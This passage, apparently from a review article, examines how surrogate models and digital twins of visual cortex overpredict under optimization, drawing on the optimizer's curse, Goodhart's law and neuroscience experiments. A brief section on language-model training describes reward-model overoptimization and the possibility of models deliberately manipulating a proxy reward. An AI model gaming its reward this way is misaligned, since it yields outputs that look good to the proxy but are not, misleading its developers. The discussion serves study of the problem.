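This is a normal density, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives −μ/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0, and therefore

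E[μ | V] = V · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the example, the factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Multiplying the winner's prediction of 3.62 by 0.8 gives 2.90, the response the neuron actually produces on average. If the mean true response is not zero, the factor applies to the prediction's distance from that mean.

The correction works however many images the researcher screened. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the researcher chooses an image using only the predictions, and the corrected value is already the average true response given those predictions. Knowing that an image ranked first therefore adds no information about its true response.

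Shrinkage can also change which image ranks first if the surrogate is less certain about some images than others. Suppose it predicts 3.5 for one image with an error standard deviation of 1, and 2.5 for another with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The shrinkage factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the corrected predictions are 1.75 and 2.0, and the second image is the better choice. When the prior is right, choosing by corrected predictions is on average at least as good as choosing by raw ones.

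The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. A prior that is much too wide, for example, barely changes the estimates, so most of the bias remains. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get these distributions. For a surrogate, researchers can use natural held-out data. If they regress the held-out responses on the predictions, the slope estimates τ²/(τ² + σ²). Noise in the recorded responses makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. Researchers can also avoid needing a prior by taking a new measurement of the target's response to the chosen image, which is unbiased because it was not used in the selection.

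### When the best natural image brings no bias

The optimizer's curse depends on the sense in which the predictions are unbiased. Smith and Winkler assume that E[V | μ] = μ, so among all images with a true response of 3, the predictions average 3. Calibration is the reverse condition, E[μ | V] = V, so among all natural images with a prediction of 3, the true responses average 3. Under either condition, the errors average zero over natural data.

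If a twin is calibrated, picking the image with the highest prediction from a set of independently drawn natural images introduces no bias, because the chosen image's average true response, given all the predictions, equals its prediction. Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't apply to calibrated predictions because they aren't unbiased in the sense it requires. They vary less than the true responses, so the images that excite the neuron most are underpredicted on average.

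Multiplying the predictions of the twin in the example by 0.8 calibrates them. For the image with the highest prediction out of 1,000, the prediction and the response then both average 2.90. But rescaling doesn't affect correlation, so the squared correlation is 0.8 both before and after calibration. The usual score for digital twins therefore can't be used to tell whether the highest predictions are too high. Calibration does lower the mean squared error, from 0.25 to 0.20.

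Training on squared error favours calibration, because the best prediction under that loss is the mean response given the image. A twin overfitted to a small data set may still make predictions that are too spread out, which would give a slope below 1 in the held-out regression described above.

Even a slope of 1 is mostly evidence about ordinary predictions. If predictions are normally distributed, the highest among 1,000 test images is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest among 1.2 million images is about 4.9, so the test set has few if any predictions that high with which to check calibration. The guarantee also requires the screened photographs to come from the same distribution as the test images.

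The guarantee doesn't hold at all for images made by gradient ascent, the step-by-step search that produces MEIs. If a surrogate is calibrated at a prediction of 5, natural images with that prediction produce an average response of 5. An image built to reach 5 isn't a random draw from those natural images, so their average doesn't apply to it. The faulty surrogate in the earlier two-variable example was almost calibrated on natural inputs, with a slope of 0.96, but its prediction for the optimized input had the wrong sign.

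### Selection noise and systematic error

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms behind it in terms of a goal G, which someone wants to increase, and a proxy M, which they can measure. In a surrogate experiment, G is the target's response and M is the surrogate's prediction.

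In the regressional form, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M selects for high noise as well as high G. This effect is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact proxy. In the extremal form, optimization moves into a region where the observed relationship between M and G no longer holds.

Model insufficiency means that the proxy is a simplification that works only in the range where people observed the system. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well over a short range, but selecting its highest values leads to the part of the curve that it fits worst. A change of regime means that the system itself behaves differently beyond some boundary. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up. For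 a neuron, the corresponding change might be a firing rate that stops rising once the stimulus is strong enough.

Correcting for selection noise doesn't fix extremal errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, recommends Bayesian reasoning for selection noise, which it calls the regressional form. It describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization gets stronger.

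After measuring the target's response to an optimized image, researchers can use shrinkage to roughly separate selection noise from errors that natural data did not reveal. They estimate the slope on natural held-out data, multiply the image's prediction by it, and compare the result with the measurement. Selection noise of the ordinary size accounts for the difference between the raw and shrunken predictions. A remaining difference too large to be chance suggests the other kind of error. In the two-variable example, shrinkage lowers the prediction from 6.71 to 6.45, while the true output is −1.34, so selection noise explains about 0.26 of a total error of 8.05.

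A trained surrogate always gives the same prediction for the same image, so rerunning it won't average the error away. Its errors behave like noise only when images are drawn at random, and a search that follows the surrogate's gradient does not draw them at random.

### Search strength and heavy-tailed errors

Random screening is a weak search because, with normal errors, the excess grows roughly as √(2 ln n). In the table, screening 1,200 times as many images raises it only from 0.72 to 1.10. Gradient ascent can produce a much larger excess. In a simple example, images have 100 by 100 pixels whose values are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the true response and the prediction are both weighted sums of the pixels. The true weights have length 1, and the surrogate's weights equal these plus an error of length 0.5 at right angles to them. On random images, this surrogate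 behaves like the twin above, with a squared correlation of 0.8.

A typical image of this kind has length √10,000 = 100. Among all images of that length, the highest prediction is 1.118 × 100, or about 112, and the true response to the same image is about 89. The prediction is now too high by about 22 instead of 0.72. Finding an image with a prediction this high by random screening would take more than 10^2000 images.

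The shrinkage factor of 0.8 still gives the right answer in this case, because the images vary equally in every direction and both functions are linear. Natural images don't vary equally in every direction, so the factor can give the wrong answer for them. A real neuron also couldn't respond 89 standard deviations above its mean, so its response would stop being linear long before that.

The distribution of the errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a measure M that equals the goal G plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for M still helps, but less than it appears to. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge true values. M and G are then negatively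 correlated among the highest values of M, so selecting harder can make the result worse.

Now suppose the twin overpredicts one natural image in 1,000, chosen at random, by an extra 10 units. The squared correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.74, which might not seem serious. If the researcher screens 100 images, the set usually contains no such image, and the image with the highest prediction has a true response of about 2.0 on average. If the researcher screens 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the set contains at least one. An overpredicted image will then almost certainly have the highest prediction, although its true response is no higher than average. The average true response of the selected image therefore falls to about 1.2, even though the researcher searched ten times as many images. A held-out set of 1,000 images would fail to reveal the fault 37% of the time, because it would contain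 no overpredicted image.

Both calculations assume that the errors are independent of the true responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a 2025 paper, formally analyzes the problem without this assumption. This is useful for surrogates because their errors may well depend on how strongly the target responds.

### Cases where researchers could check the truth

To measure how badly a search exploits a surrogate, we need the target's response to the images or designs that the search produces. Granley, Relic and Beyeler (2022) could compute this response exactly in *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses*, because their target was a computer model. The model predicts what a blind person with a retinal implant would see when a 15-by-15 grid of electrodes stimulates the retina. For each of four simulated patients, the researchers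 trained a neural network on random stimulation patterns as a surrogate for this model. On 10,000 held-out patterns per patient, the mean absolute error was between 0.008 and 0.019, and the predicted images looked almost identical to the correct ones.

The team then trained a second network, the encoder, to choose stimulation patterns that would make the patient see a given handwritten digit. During training, the encoder received feedback only from the surrogate, and it often chose patterns for which the surrogate predicted a good digit but the original model produced something drastically different. Granley and colleagues call these patterns "almost adversarial". The mismatch was larger at extreme settings, such as very high frequency with low amplitude.

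To test the encoder, they fed its patterns through the original model and ran a digit classifier on the output. Across the four patients, the classifier's accuracy was 18% to 54% of its accuracy on the original digits. With an encoder trained on the original model instead, the figure was 89% to 98%. Part of this difference may be because the second encoder could also adjust pulse duration, which the surrogate left out. But a simple rule that kept frequency and pulse duration fixed and set each electrode's amplitude from the brightness of one pixel reached 29% to 90%, and it beat the surrogate-trained encoder for every patient.

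An earlier encoder from the same group had worked better with a surrogate. Granley and colleagues suspect the size of the search space explains the difference, because the new encoder could also vary frequency. They advise against using a surrogate in this way unless the original model is simple or the space of stimuli is small.

The same problem arises in offline model-based optimization, where a researcher has a fixed set of designs with known scores, such as wing shapes or DNA sequences. The researcher fits a surrogate to them and searches for a design with a higher predicted score, but can't take new measurements during the search. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that the data may contain few designs in the region where the best ones lie, so the search tends to end up where the surrogate is unreliable. *ROOT* (2025) describes the predictions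 there as often erratic. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) adds that errors propagate as a gradient search moves away from the data, since each step starts from a point that earlier errors helped to choose. Many methods in this field therefore make the surrogate or the search more conservative.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) disputes the assumption that a surrogate with a low enough mean squared error will lead to good designs. In its theoretical analysis, the dominant source of error in the final result is the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs. It also proves tighter guarantees for surrogates trained to rank designs than for those trained to predict scores. A search for the best design needs only the order of the candidates. A surrogate that overpredicts every score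 by 10 has a large squared error but still picks the right design, whereas one with a small average error can rank a bad design first. However, a surrogate that ranks the known designs correctly may still rank new ones incorrectly, so the mismatch is still a source of error.

*WingBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents search for better aircraft wings, involves both mechanisms. The agents can query a fast surrogate up to 4,096 times, and fluid-dynamics simulations give more accurate results. The paper attributes the surrogate's overly high predictions to the optimizer's curse, but adds that the variance of its errors is largest away from the training data, where optimization pushes the designs. The search also favors designs with faults that the surrogate cannot detect, because their predicted scores include no penalty for those faults. The same effect occurred when agents fitted their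 own surrogates.

The winner's curse also applies to decision rules, or policies. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) considers policies optimized using a learned model of their outcomes. Even if the model is highly accurate, the chosen policy's predicted value can be far above its true value. The paper characterizes the trade-off between a policy's expected value and its z-score, which is the size of an estimated effect relative to its uncertainty.

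In language-model training, the surrogate is often a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early study of what happens when this training goes too far, compared a proxy reward model with a "gold" score that stood for true quality. The paper gives answer length as a possible source of error in the proxy. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, the proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score produces longer answers that are no better. The surrogate in the two-variable example had the same kind of fault.

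Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could. Their results are therefore little evidence of how today's much more capable models behave when optimized against a proxy.

Estimates can be too high even with only one candidate, if people keep it only when it scores well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased over all trials. But if a loop accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measured effects of accepted changes are too high by about 1.53e on average. Accepted changes appear to improve the system by about 0.53e on average, but they make it worse by e.

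## How much accuracy do digital twins and other brain encoding models lose on unfamiliar images?

Digital twins and other encoding models, which predict brain activity from a stimulus, lose from almost nothing to about 80% of their usual score on unfamiliar images, depending on the images and the model. To measure this loss, researchers choose test images without using the model's predictions, for instance by colour, and then compare those predictions with recorded responses. This separates the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of selecting for high predictions.

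### Photographs with unusual colour or contrast

Even ordinary photographs can cause a large loss of accuracy if they are unlike the training images. For *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded seven macaques' responses to 8,233 photographs of objects, people and animals. Their dataset, MacaqueITBench, covers 109 sessions and 640 electrodes, most of them in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The team knew of only one earlier study, by Ren and Bashivan, that compared how well such models fit different types of image.

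They built encoding models from eight pretrained image networks, which they did not train further. They passed each photograph through a network, took the activations just before its final layer, and fitted a linear function from these to the responses at each electrode. For the usual test, they set aside a random quarter of the photographs in a session, fitted the linear function to the rest, and predicted the responses to the quarter they had set aside. For the harder tests, they set aside the quarter with the highest or lowest hue, contrast, saturation, intensity or colour temperature. The training sets were the same size in both cases, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference in accuracy.

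The score was the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for the noise ceiling. Every network scored lower on the harder tests. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, scored 0.33 times as high on photographs with the highest hue values as on random photographs. Among the tests on high values, the best ratio was 0.66, for CLIP (a network trained on images and text) on photographs with a high colour temperature. The worst was 0.2, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on highly saturated photographs. The loss also appeared on photographs with unusually low values, and when the team used activations from intermediate layers.

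If the training set contains no photograph with a contrast above some cutoff, the usual score does not guarantee accuracy on photographs above it. In this case, the loss of accuracy on the held-out photographs was large, even though they came from the same collection as the training photographs and would look unremarkable to most people.

Part of the drop could come from the test sets rather than from larger errors. The earlier twin has an error standard deviation of 0.5 and a squared correlation of 0.8 when the true responses have a variance of 1. If a set of similar images reduces that variance to 0.25, the same errors give a squared correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The ratio is then 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, although the predictions are no less accurate. Photographs with similar saturation might produce more similar responses and lower the score in this way. This probably doesn't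 explain the worst results, though, because a ratio of 0.2 would require the variance to fall to about 0.05, and highly saturated photographs still show many different objects.

Correlation can also miss errors. If a model overpredicted the response to every highly saturated photograph by the same amount, its correlation on those photographs would not change. But a researcher who used the model to compare responses to saturated and dull photographs would get the difference wrong.

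Madan and colleagues did not train the networks on neural data, and they think it plausible that the networks' original training included similar photographs. In that case, the networks may have processed the test photographs normally, and the errors would come from the linear function that converts their activations into neural responses. Although that function is simple, it can still rely on correlations between activations that hold for the photographs used to fit it but not for the test photographs.

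### Noise, words and gratings in a brain scanner

Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, tested models on images much further from ordinary photographs. They started from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains eight people's functional MRI responses to more than 70,000 natural scenes. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen and so reflects the combined activity of many neurons. The researchers scanned the same people again as they viewed 284 new images, and released the results as NSD-synthetic. The new images included 112 spiral gratings, 64 images of coloured noise, single words, grey noise, a few natural scenes, and scenes that were turned upside down, reduced to pure black and white, or replaced with line drawings.

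Their first encoding model used AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They compressed its activations to 250 numbers per image and, using only natural scenes, fitted a linear regression to predict the response at each point on the surface of the visual cortex from these numbers. After correction for the noise ceiling, the model explained less of the variance in responses to the synthetic images than in responses to held-out natural scenes, in both early and high-level visual areas. Noisy recordings can't account for this, because the signal was cleaner for the synthetic images. The stimulus explained roughly 36% to 80% of the variance in single responses to synthetic images, compared with 20% to 60% for natural scenes.

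The loss depended heavily on the type of image. An encoding model built from a vision transformer explained 40.18% of the explainable variance for the manipulated scenes as a group, which included upside-down scenes and line drawings. This was about as much as it explained for held-out natural scenes. For spiral gratings, it explained 13.37%, a third as much as for the manipulated scenes.

No single number can describe a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images. An overall score on synthetic images, like one on natural images, depends on the mix of images in the set. Spiral gratings make up 39% of NSD-synthetic, so a set with more line drawings and fewer gratings would probably have shown a smaller loss.

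Gifford and colleagues also found that the usual test overstated accuracy on natural scenes. Responses recorded in the same scan session share influences unrelated to the images, such as how alert the person was, and the natural test data came from the same sessions as the training data. When they trained and tested on separate sessions, the average score on natural scenes fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the score on synthetic images changed by only 0.18 points. The score on synthetic images was still lower, but part of the original gap came from the shared sessions rather than the images.

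Other differences between the two sets of recordings are harder to remove. The participants saw each synthetic image for two seconds instead of three, and they performed different tasks while viewing it. Longer viewing usually produces larger responses, but correlation ignores overall scale. Some words also appeared 6 degrees to the left or right of centre, outside the area the natural scenes covered. A model trained on those scenes has no data on brain responses to anything shown there, and the researchers warn that it may predict these images poorly.

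### Predicting the loss from the distance to the training data

If researchers could tell in advance which images a model will predict poorly, they could avoid those images or record more data on them. Both groups tested whether accuracy falls as images get farther from the training data, but they measured distance differently.

Madan and colleagues measured it between images. They represented each photograph by its vector of ResNet-18 activations, found the most similar training photograph for each test photograph, and averaged over the test set:

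D = (1/n) Σ_j min_k ( 1 − u_j · v_k / (‖u_j‖ ‖v_k‖) )

where u_j is the vector for test photograph j, v_k is the vector for training photograph k, and n is the number of test photographs. The quantity in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

To test this measure, they picked a random photograph in each session and sorted the others by their distance from it. They trained on photographs from the nearest 80%, discarded the next 10% to leave a gap, and divided the farthest 10% into a near and a far test set. Accuracy was lower on the near set than on the ordinary test set, and lowest on the far set. The rank correlation between D and accuracy was −0.49 across all sessions and these three kinds of test set, and −0.45 across the tests based on colour, contrast and similar properties. D predicted accuracy better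 than two standard measures of the difference between distributions, one of which depends on how easily a classifier can tell training images from test images.

Gifford and colleagues instead measured distance between brain responses. They used multidimensional scaling, which places similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map, and calculated how far the responses to each type of synthetic image were from the responses to natural scenes. The vision transformer model's accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew (rank correlation −0.36). They also used the model to identify which of 64 images a person had seen, by comparing the recorded response with the model's predicted response to each image. The correct image tended to be further down the model's ranking as the distance grew (rank correlation 0.65).

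The researchers then repeated the test using only natural scenes. They divided the brain responses into 15 clusters, trained the model on 14 of them, and tested it on 284 images from the most distant cluster. The model was less accurate on these photographs than on ordinary held-out scenes, but more accurate than on the synthetic images. The order was the same when the researchers chose the photographs by a network's activations instead of by brain responses.

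A researcher planning an in-silico experiment can use only distances between images, because measuring distances between responses requires the recordings that the experiment is meant to replace. Image distance is still a rough guide, since a rank correlation of −0.49 means that it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks.

One reason may be that distance treats every direction alike. A small step that breaks a correlation in the training data can cause a larger error than a large step that preserves it. In the earlier two-variable example, the faulty surrogate is exactly right at (5, 5), although no input in a typical sample of a thousand lies within a distance of 2 of that point. Its error is 4 at the ablated point (0, 2), which is closer to the natural inputs but breaks that correlation.

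### Differences between models that natural images hide

Researchers often use held-out scores to choose between models, but the models' ranking can change on unfamiliar images because some lose more accuracy than others. Gifford and colleagues found that, on natural scenes, AlexNet predicted responses better in early visual areas and the vision transformer did better in higher areas, with differences of no more than about 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the synthetic images, the vision transformer did better in both early and higher areas, by up to 25 points.

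The same thing happened with two networks that share an architecture. ResNet-50 learned to classify labelled images, while MoCo learned without labels to recognize altered versions of the same image. On natural scenes, ResNet-50 predicted responses better in higher visual areas and MoCo predicted them better in early ones, with differences of up to 5 points. On the synthetic images, MoCo was better in both, by up to 10 points.

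Gifford and colleagues suggest that MoCo may have an advantage because its training images included grey and blurred versions of photographs. Most of the synthetic images are grey, so they may have been closer to MoCo's training images than to ResNet-50's, even though both encoding models learned to predict brain responses from the same natural scenes. For a surrogate built on a pretrained network, an image may be off-distribution relative to the network's original training images but not relative to the images used to fit it to the brain, or vice versa.

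The choice of test images can change a scientific conclusion as well as a ranking. Gifford and colleagues cite a study by St-Yves and colleagues that compared two kinds of encoding model, one in which successive visual areas build on one another and one without this hierarchy. The models without the hierarchy predicted responses to the synthetic images better, but the difference was much less apparent on natural scenes. St-Yves and colleagues concluded that areas V1 to V4 may serve several independent functions instead of forming one processing sequence. Their evidence for this conclusion would have been much weaker if they had tested only on natural scenes.

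### Sharpened images in mice

Kasagi, Hieda and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization under Augmented Stimuli*, used convolutional twins of mouse visual cortex to look for ways of altering images that would yield better data from each recording, because state-of-the-art twins need more recordings than most laboratories can make. They tried various transformations on the twins, then tested selected ones on real mice. Two transformations increased the neurons' responses and made it faster to train new twins, but sharpening consistently failed to produce the responses that the twins had predicted.

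Sharpening an image strengthens its high spatial frequencies, the fine detail where brightness changes over short distances. Kasagi and colleagues think the mismatch probably arose because convolutional networks are biased toward these frequencies. A twin with this bias would give fine detail more weight than the mouse's neurons do, so its predictions would be less accurate on sharpened images. Neurons in mouse V1 tend to prefer coarse patterns, which fits this explanation.

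An ordinary held-out test could easily miss such a fault. In natural images, fine detail is usually weak and often occurs at the same edges as coarser changes in brightness. A twin that wrongly attributes part of a neuron's response to fine detail can therefore still predict responses to natural images well, as in the two-variable example. Sharpening can expose the error by strengthening fine detail relative to the coarser changes.

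The team also tested other kinds of twin. Those with a more suitable sensitivity to spatial frequency correctly predicted the responses to sharpened images, and a recurrent model, which carries information forward from one step to the next, matched the real cortex better than convolutional or vision transformer models did. This supports the proposed cause but doesn't prove it, because a recurrent model differs from a convolutional one in more than its response to fine detail. Results also normally fall somewhat short of predictions when transformations are selected by their predicted benefit, but that would not explain why the failure was consistent or why it depended on the type of model.

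A vision transformer generalized better than AlexNet in the human data, but in mice it was less like the real cortex than the recurrent model was. The two studies differ in species, recordings and test images, so neither shows which architecture is best in general.

### From natural video to new types of stimulus

Some twins keep much of their accuracy on stimuli unlike their training data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a twin of mouse visual cortex on an unusually large dataset, with more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the part of the model trained on all eight mice together, which they call the foundation core, and adapted the rest to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of responses to natural video from each. For comparison,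 they trained individual models of the same design from scratch on each new mouse.

The researchers tested both kinds of model on new natural videos and on five types of stimulus not used in training: still photographs, drifting Gabor patches (small patches of striped pattern), flashing dots, noise patterns that moved in one direction, and fields of moving dots. For each neuron, they divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by its noise ceiling, then took the median across neurons.

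The models with the foundation core were more accurate on every type of stimulus. On natural video, they scored above 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while the individual models needed more than 60 minutes. On drifting Gabor patches, they scored above 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, and the individual models needed more than an hour to do as well.

These scores are thresholds reached with different amounts of data, so they give only a rough idea of the loss. Squaring them, to match the scores used by Madan and colleagues, gives about 0.42 for natural video and 0.30 for Gabor patches, a ratio of roughly 0.7. This is slightly above the best ratio of 0.66 in the macaque tests on high values, even though a Gabor patch seems a much bigger change than a colourful photograph. But the recordings, species and models all differ, so the comparison can't show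 why the mouse twin did better.

The comparison within the mouse study is more informative because the individual and foundation models had the same design. Adding natural data from other mice improved predictions for natural video and for all five new types of stimulus. Natural video may vary at least slightly in the directions that matter for Gabor patches and moving dots. If so, more natural data narrows the range of plausible surrogates, as it did in the two-variable example. The proof that more natural data can't help applies only when two possible targets agree on all of it.

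In three further mice, Wang and colleagues used moving noise patterns to measure the preferred orientation of about 30,000 neurons, then repeated the measurement on the twin. Among the 11% of neurons that the twin predicted to be most strongly tuned, its estimate of the preferred orientation differed from the real one by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for random guesses. They also used flashing dots to find the part of the screen that each neuron responded to. For neurons with strong predicted tuning, the twin's estimate was off by about 2 degrees of the visual field.

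The researchers chose these neurons by how strongly they were tuned in the twin, not in the animal. This makes the test realistic, since someone with only the twin would have to choose them the same way. However, the test doesn't show how well the twin does on the 57% of neurons below the looser threshold. The small angular errors also don't guarantee that the twin accurately predicts the response to each pattern. Preferred orientation depends only on where a neuron's response peaks, and a twin could locate that peak correctly but be wrong about how strongly the neuron responds there.

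The Sensorium competitions let groups compare their models on the same recordings of mouse visual cortex. The 2022 edition used still images, and its successor moved to video because animals live in a changing environment (*The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity*). The video edition ranked entries separately on natural video and on out-of-distribution stimuli (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2024, *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition*), so groups can see whether an improvement on natural video carries over to the out-of-distribution stimuli.

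Such comparisons also have to control what information a model receives. *OmniMouse* (2026) describes a model of mouse visual cortex that can take recorded neural activity as input, along with video and the animal's behaviour. Given one second of activity, the model forecast the next second about as well as when it received the full two seconds of video instead. A high score could therefore come partly from patterns in the neurons' recent activity. An in-silico experiment with a new image has no recorded activity to supply, so the relevant score is the one the model gets from the stimulus alone. For its comparison with Sensorium entries, the paper includes a version trained to predict responses only from video and behaviour, as the other entries do.

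### Twins with equal scores and different internal features

Wang and colleagues could check their twin against neurons because they had shown the mice the same artificial patterns. Without such recordings, researchers can still examine what a twin has learned. Lima and colleagues did this for eight twins of mouse V1 that were trained on the same data and differed only in the visual encoder, the part that processes each video frame. Two predicted neural responses to held-out video almost equally well. One used a plain convolutional encoder from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, and the other used SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network.

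| Measure | Xu and colleagues' encoder | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with held-out neural responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Accuracy in identifying orientation | 0.776 | 0.614 |
| Score for detecting a faint target | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Score for identifying motion direction | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The researchers measured orientation accuracy by freezing each twin, running 20,000 gratings through its encoder, and training a linear classifier to predict which of eight ranges each grating's orientation fell into from the encoder's 108 output values. They tested the classifier on 10,000 gratings with different contrast, blur, noise and stripe spacing. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125. The twins did about equally well on the other two tasks, so the difference was specific to orientation.

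This accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract orientation from the encoder's output. It does not measure the twin's error against neurons, because no mouse saw the gratings and the classifier bypassed the part of the twin that predicts neural responses. The twin with the lower accuracy might still predict real responses to gratings better, because its encoder could represent orientation in a form that the twin's later, nonlinear parts can use but a linear classifier can't easily use. A twin could also assign the wrong preferred orientation to every neuron even if its encoder represented orientation very clearly.

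The difference between the two twins, 0.162, is also uncertain. Lima and colleagues trained each twin three times from different random starting points, and SqueezeNet's orientation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.091 across these runs, more than half the difference.

Across all eight architectures, twins that predicted neural responses better also tended to do better on the orientation task, with a correlation of 0.79. The held-out score was therefore somewhat informative about the encoders' features, even though it could not distinguish these two twins. Researchers would have to show gratings to the mice and record from the same neurons to find out which of the two predicts those responses more accurately.

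## When an image is optimized on a digital twin, does the real neuron respond as predicted?

When researchers optimize an image on a digital twin and show it to the animal, the neuron usually responds more strongly to it than to comparison images. There is much less evidence that the neuron responds as strongly as the twin predicted. Because these images are selected for their high predicted responses, the optimizer's curse adds to any error caused by their being unlike the training data.

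### The inception loop

Walker and Sinz (2019) developed a procedure they call an inception loop and tested it in the primary visual cortex of five awake mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a convolutional twin on these recordings and used it to generate an MEI for each of 150 neurons. Over the following days, they found the same neurons again by matching each recording to a three-dimensional scan of the tissue. They then showed the mouse all 150 MEIs 20 times each, along with control images, and compared the responses.

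They generated the MEIs by gradient ascent from random noise. At each step they averaged the gradient over four twins trained from different random weights, so a fault in one twin had less influence on the image. They also reduced the fine detail in each update and blurred the image after every step. Finally, they gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast.

There are two standards for success. The ordinal standard requires the optimized image to drive the neuron harder than the control images do. The quantitative standard requires the measured response to equal the predicted one, within the noise. Suppose a twin predicts 10 spikes for the best control photograph and 15 for the optimized image, and the neuron fires 8 and 9. The twin meets the ordinal standard, but the real increase is 12.5%, not the predicted 50%.

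Many experiments report the correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is a stricter test than the ordinal standard and a looser one than the quantitative standard. A high correlation requires the predicted responses to be roughly right relative to each other across many images, but it doesn't depend on their scale. A researcher could test the quantitative standard by plotting measured against predicted responses and checking whether the points for optimized images lie on the line where the two are equal.

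### Most exciting images in mouse V1

On the original photographs, the twin in the mouse experiment reached 77.8% of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed. Walker and Sinz compared its MEIs with several controls. They removed the nonlinearities from the network's core and optimized an image for each neuron on this simpler model. They also searched a fine grid of Gabor patches, which textbooks describe as ideal for V1, for the one with the highest predicted response. Finally, they screened 5,000 new photographs, masked to match the MEI in size, position and contrast, and showed the best one with and without its mask.

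| Control image | Neurons tested | MEI stronger | MEI significantly stronger | Control significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for the simpler model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph without the mask | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with the simpler model covers all five mice, and the other comparisons come from one mouse. The MEIs met the ordinal standard against every control for the neurons as a group, but not for every neuron. For 36 of the 150 neurons, the masked photograph produced at least as strong a response as the MEI, although the MEI was supposed to be the twin's optimum. Noise can explain many of these reversals, but probably not all 11 significant ones, because a test at the 5% level would produce only about four in that direction if the two images were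 equally effective for every neuron. The twin therefore seems to have ranked the images wrongly for several neurons.

The evidence on the quantitative standard is weaker. For each neuron, Walker and Sinz correlated the predicted and measured responses across all 150 MEIs, most of them made for other neurons. The correlation averaged 0.68. It was 0.89 for an example neuron whose responses they plotted, but the plot is in arbitrary units, so it doesn't show whether the twin predicted the size of the responses correctly.

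A single image can also account for much of such a correlation, since few of the MEIs raised any given neuron above its baseline. If a twin predicted none of the differences between a neuron's responses to the other 149 images, but the predicted and measured responses to the neuron's own MEI were both 10 standard deviations above the rest, the correlation would still be 0.40. At 15 standard deviations it would be 0.60. Part of the reported 0.68 could therefore come from the twin predicting a high response to each neuron's own MEI.

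### Driving V4 beyond its natural range

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, report that optimized images pushed the activity of chosen sites in macaque V4 beyond naturally occurring levels. Their earlier conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), gives counts for two monkeys. They recorded from implanted electrodes and refer to "sites" because each electrode may pick up several neurons. Their natural images were 640 pictures of computer-rendered objects over unrelated photographs. The twin combined features from AlexNet to predict each site's response.

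For each site, they optimized five images from different random starting points and showed them to the monkey on later days. They counted only sites whose responses to a fixed set of 25 natural images stayed consistent across days, which left 62. At 41 of these (66%), at least one of the five images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 natural pictures had. At 54 (87%), at least one produced a response above 95% of the strongest response to those pictures. For three sites, the search failed in the twin, so they had no optimized images to test in the monkey.

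The predicted ordering held at about two-thirds of the sites. The control was in one respect better than those in the mouse experiment. The researchers chose the best of the 640 pictures using recorded responses, so the twin's errors could not lead them to pick a weak one.

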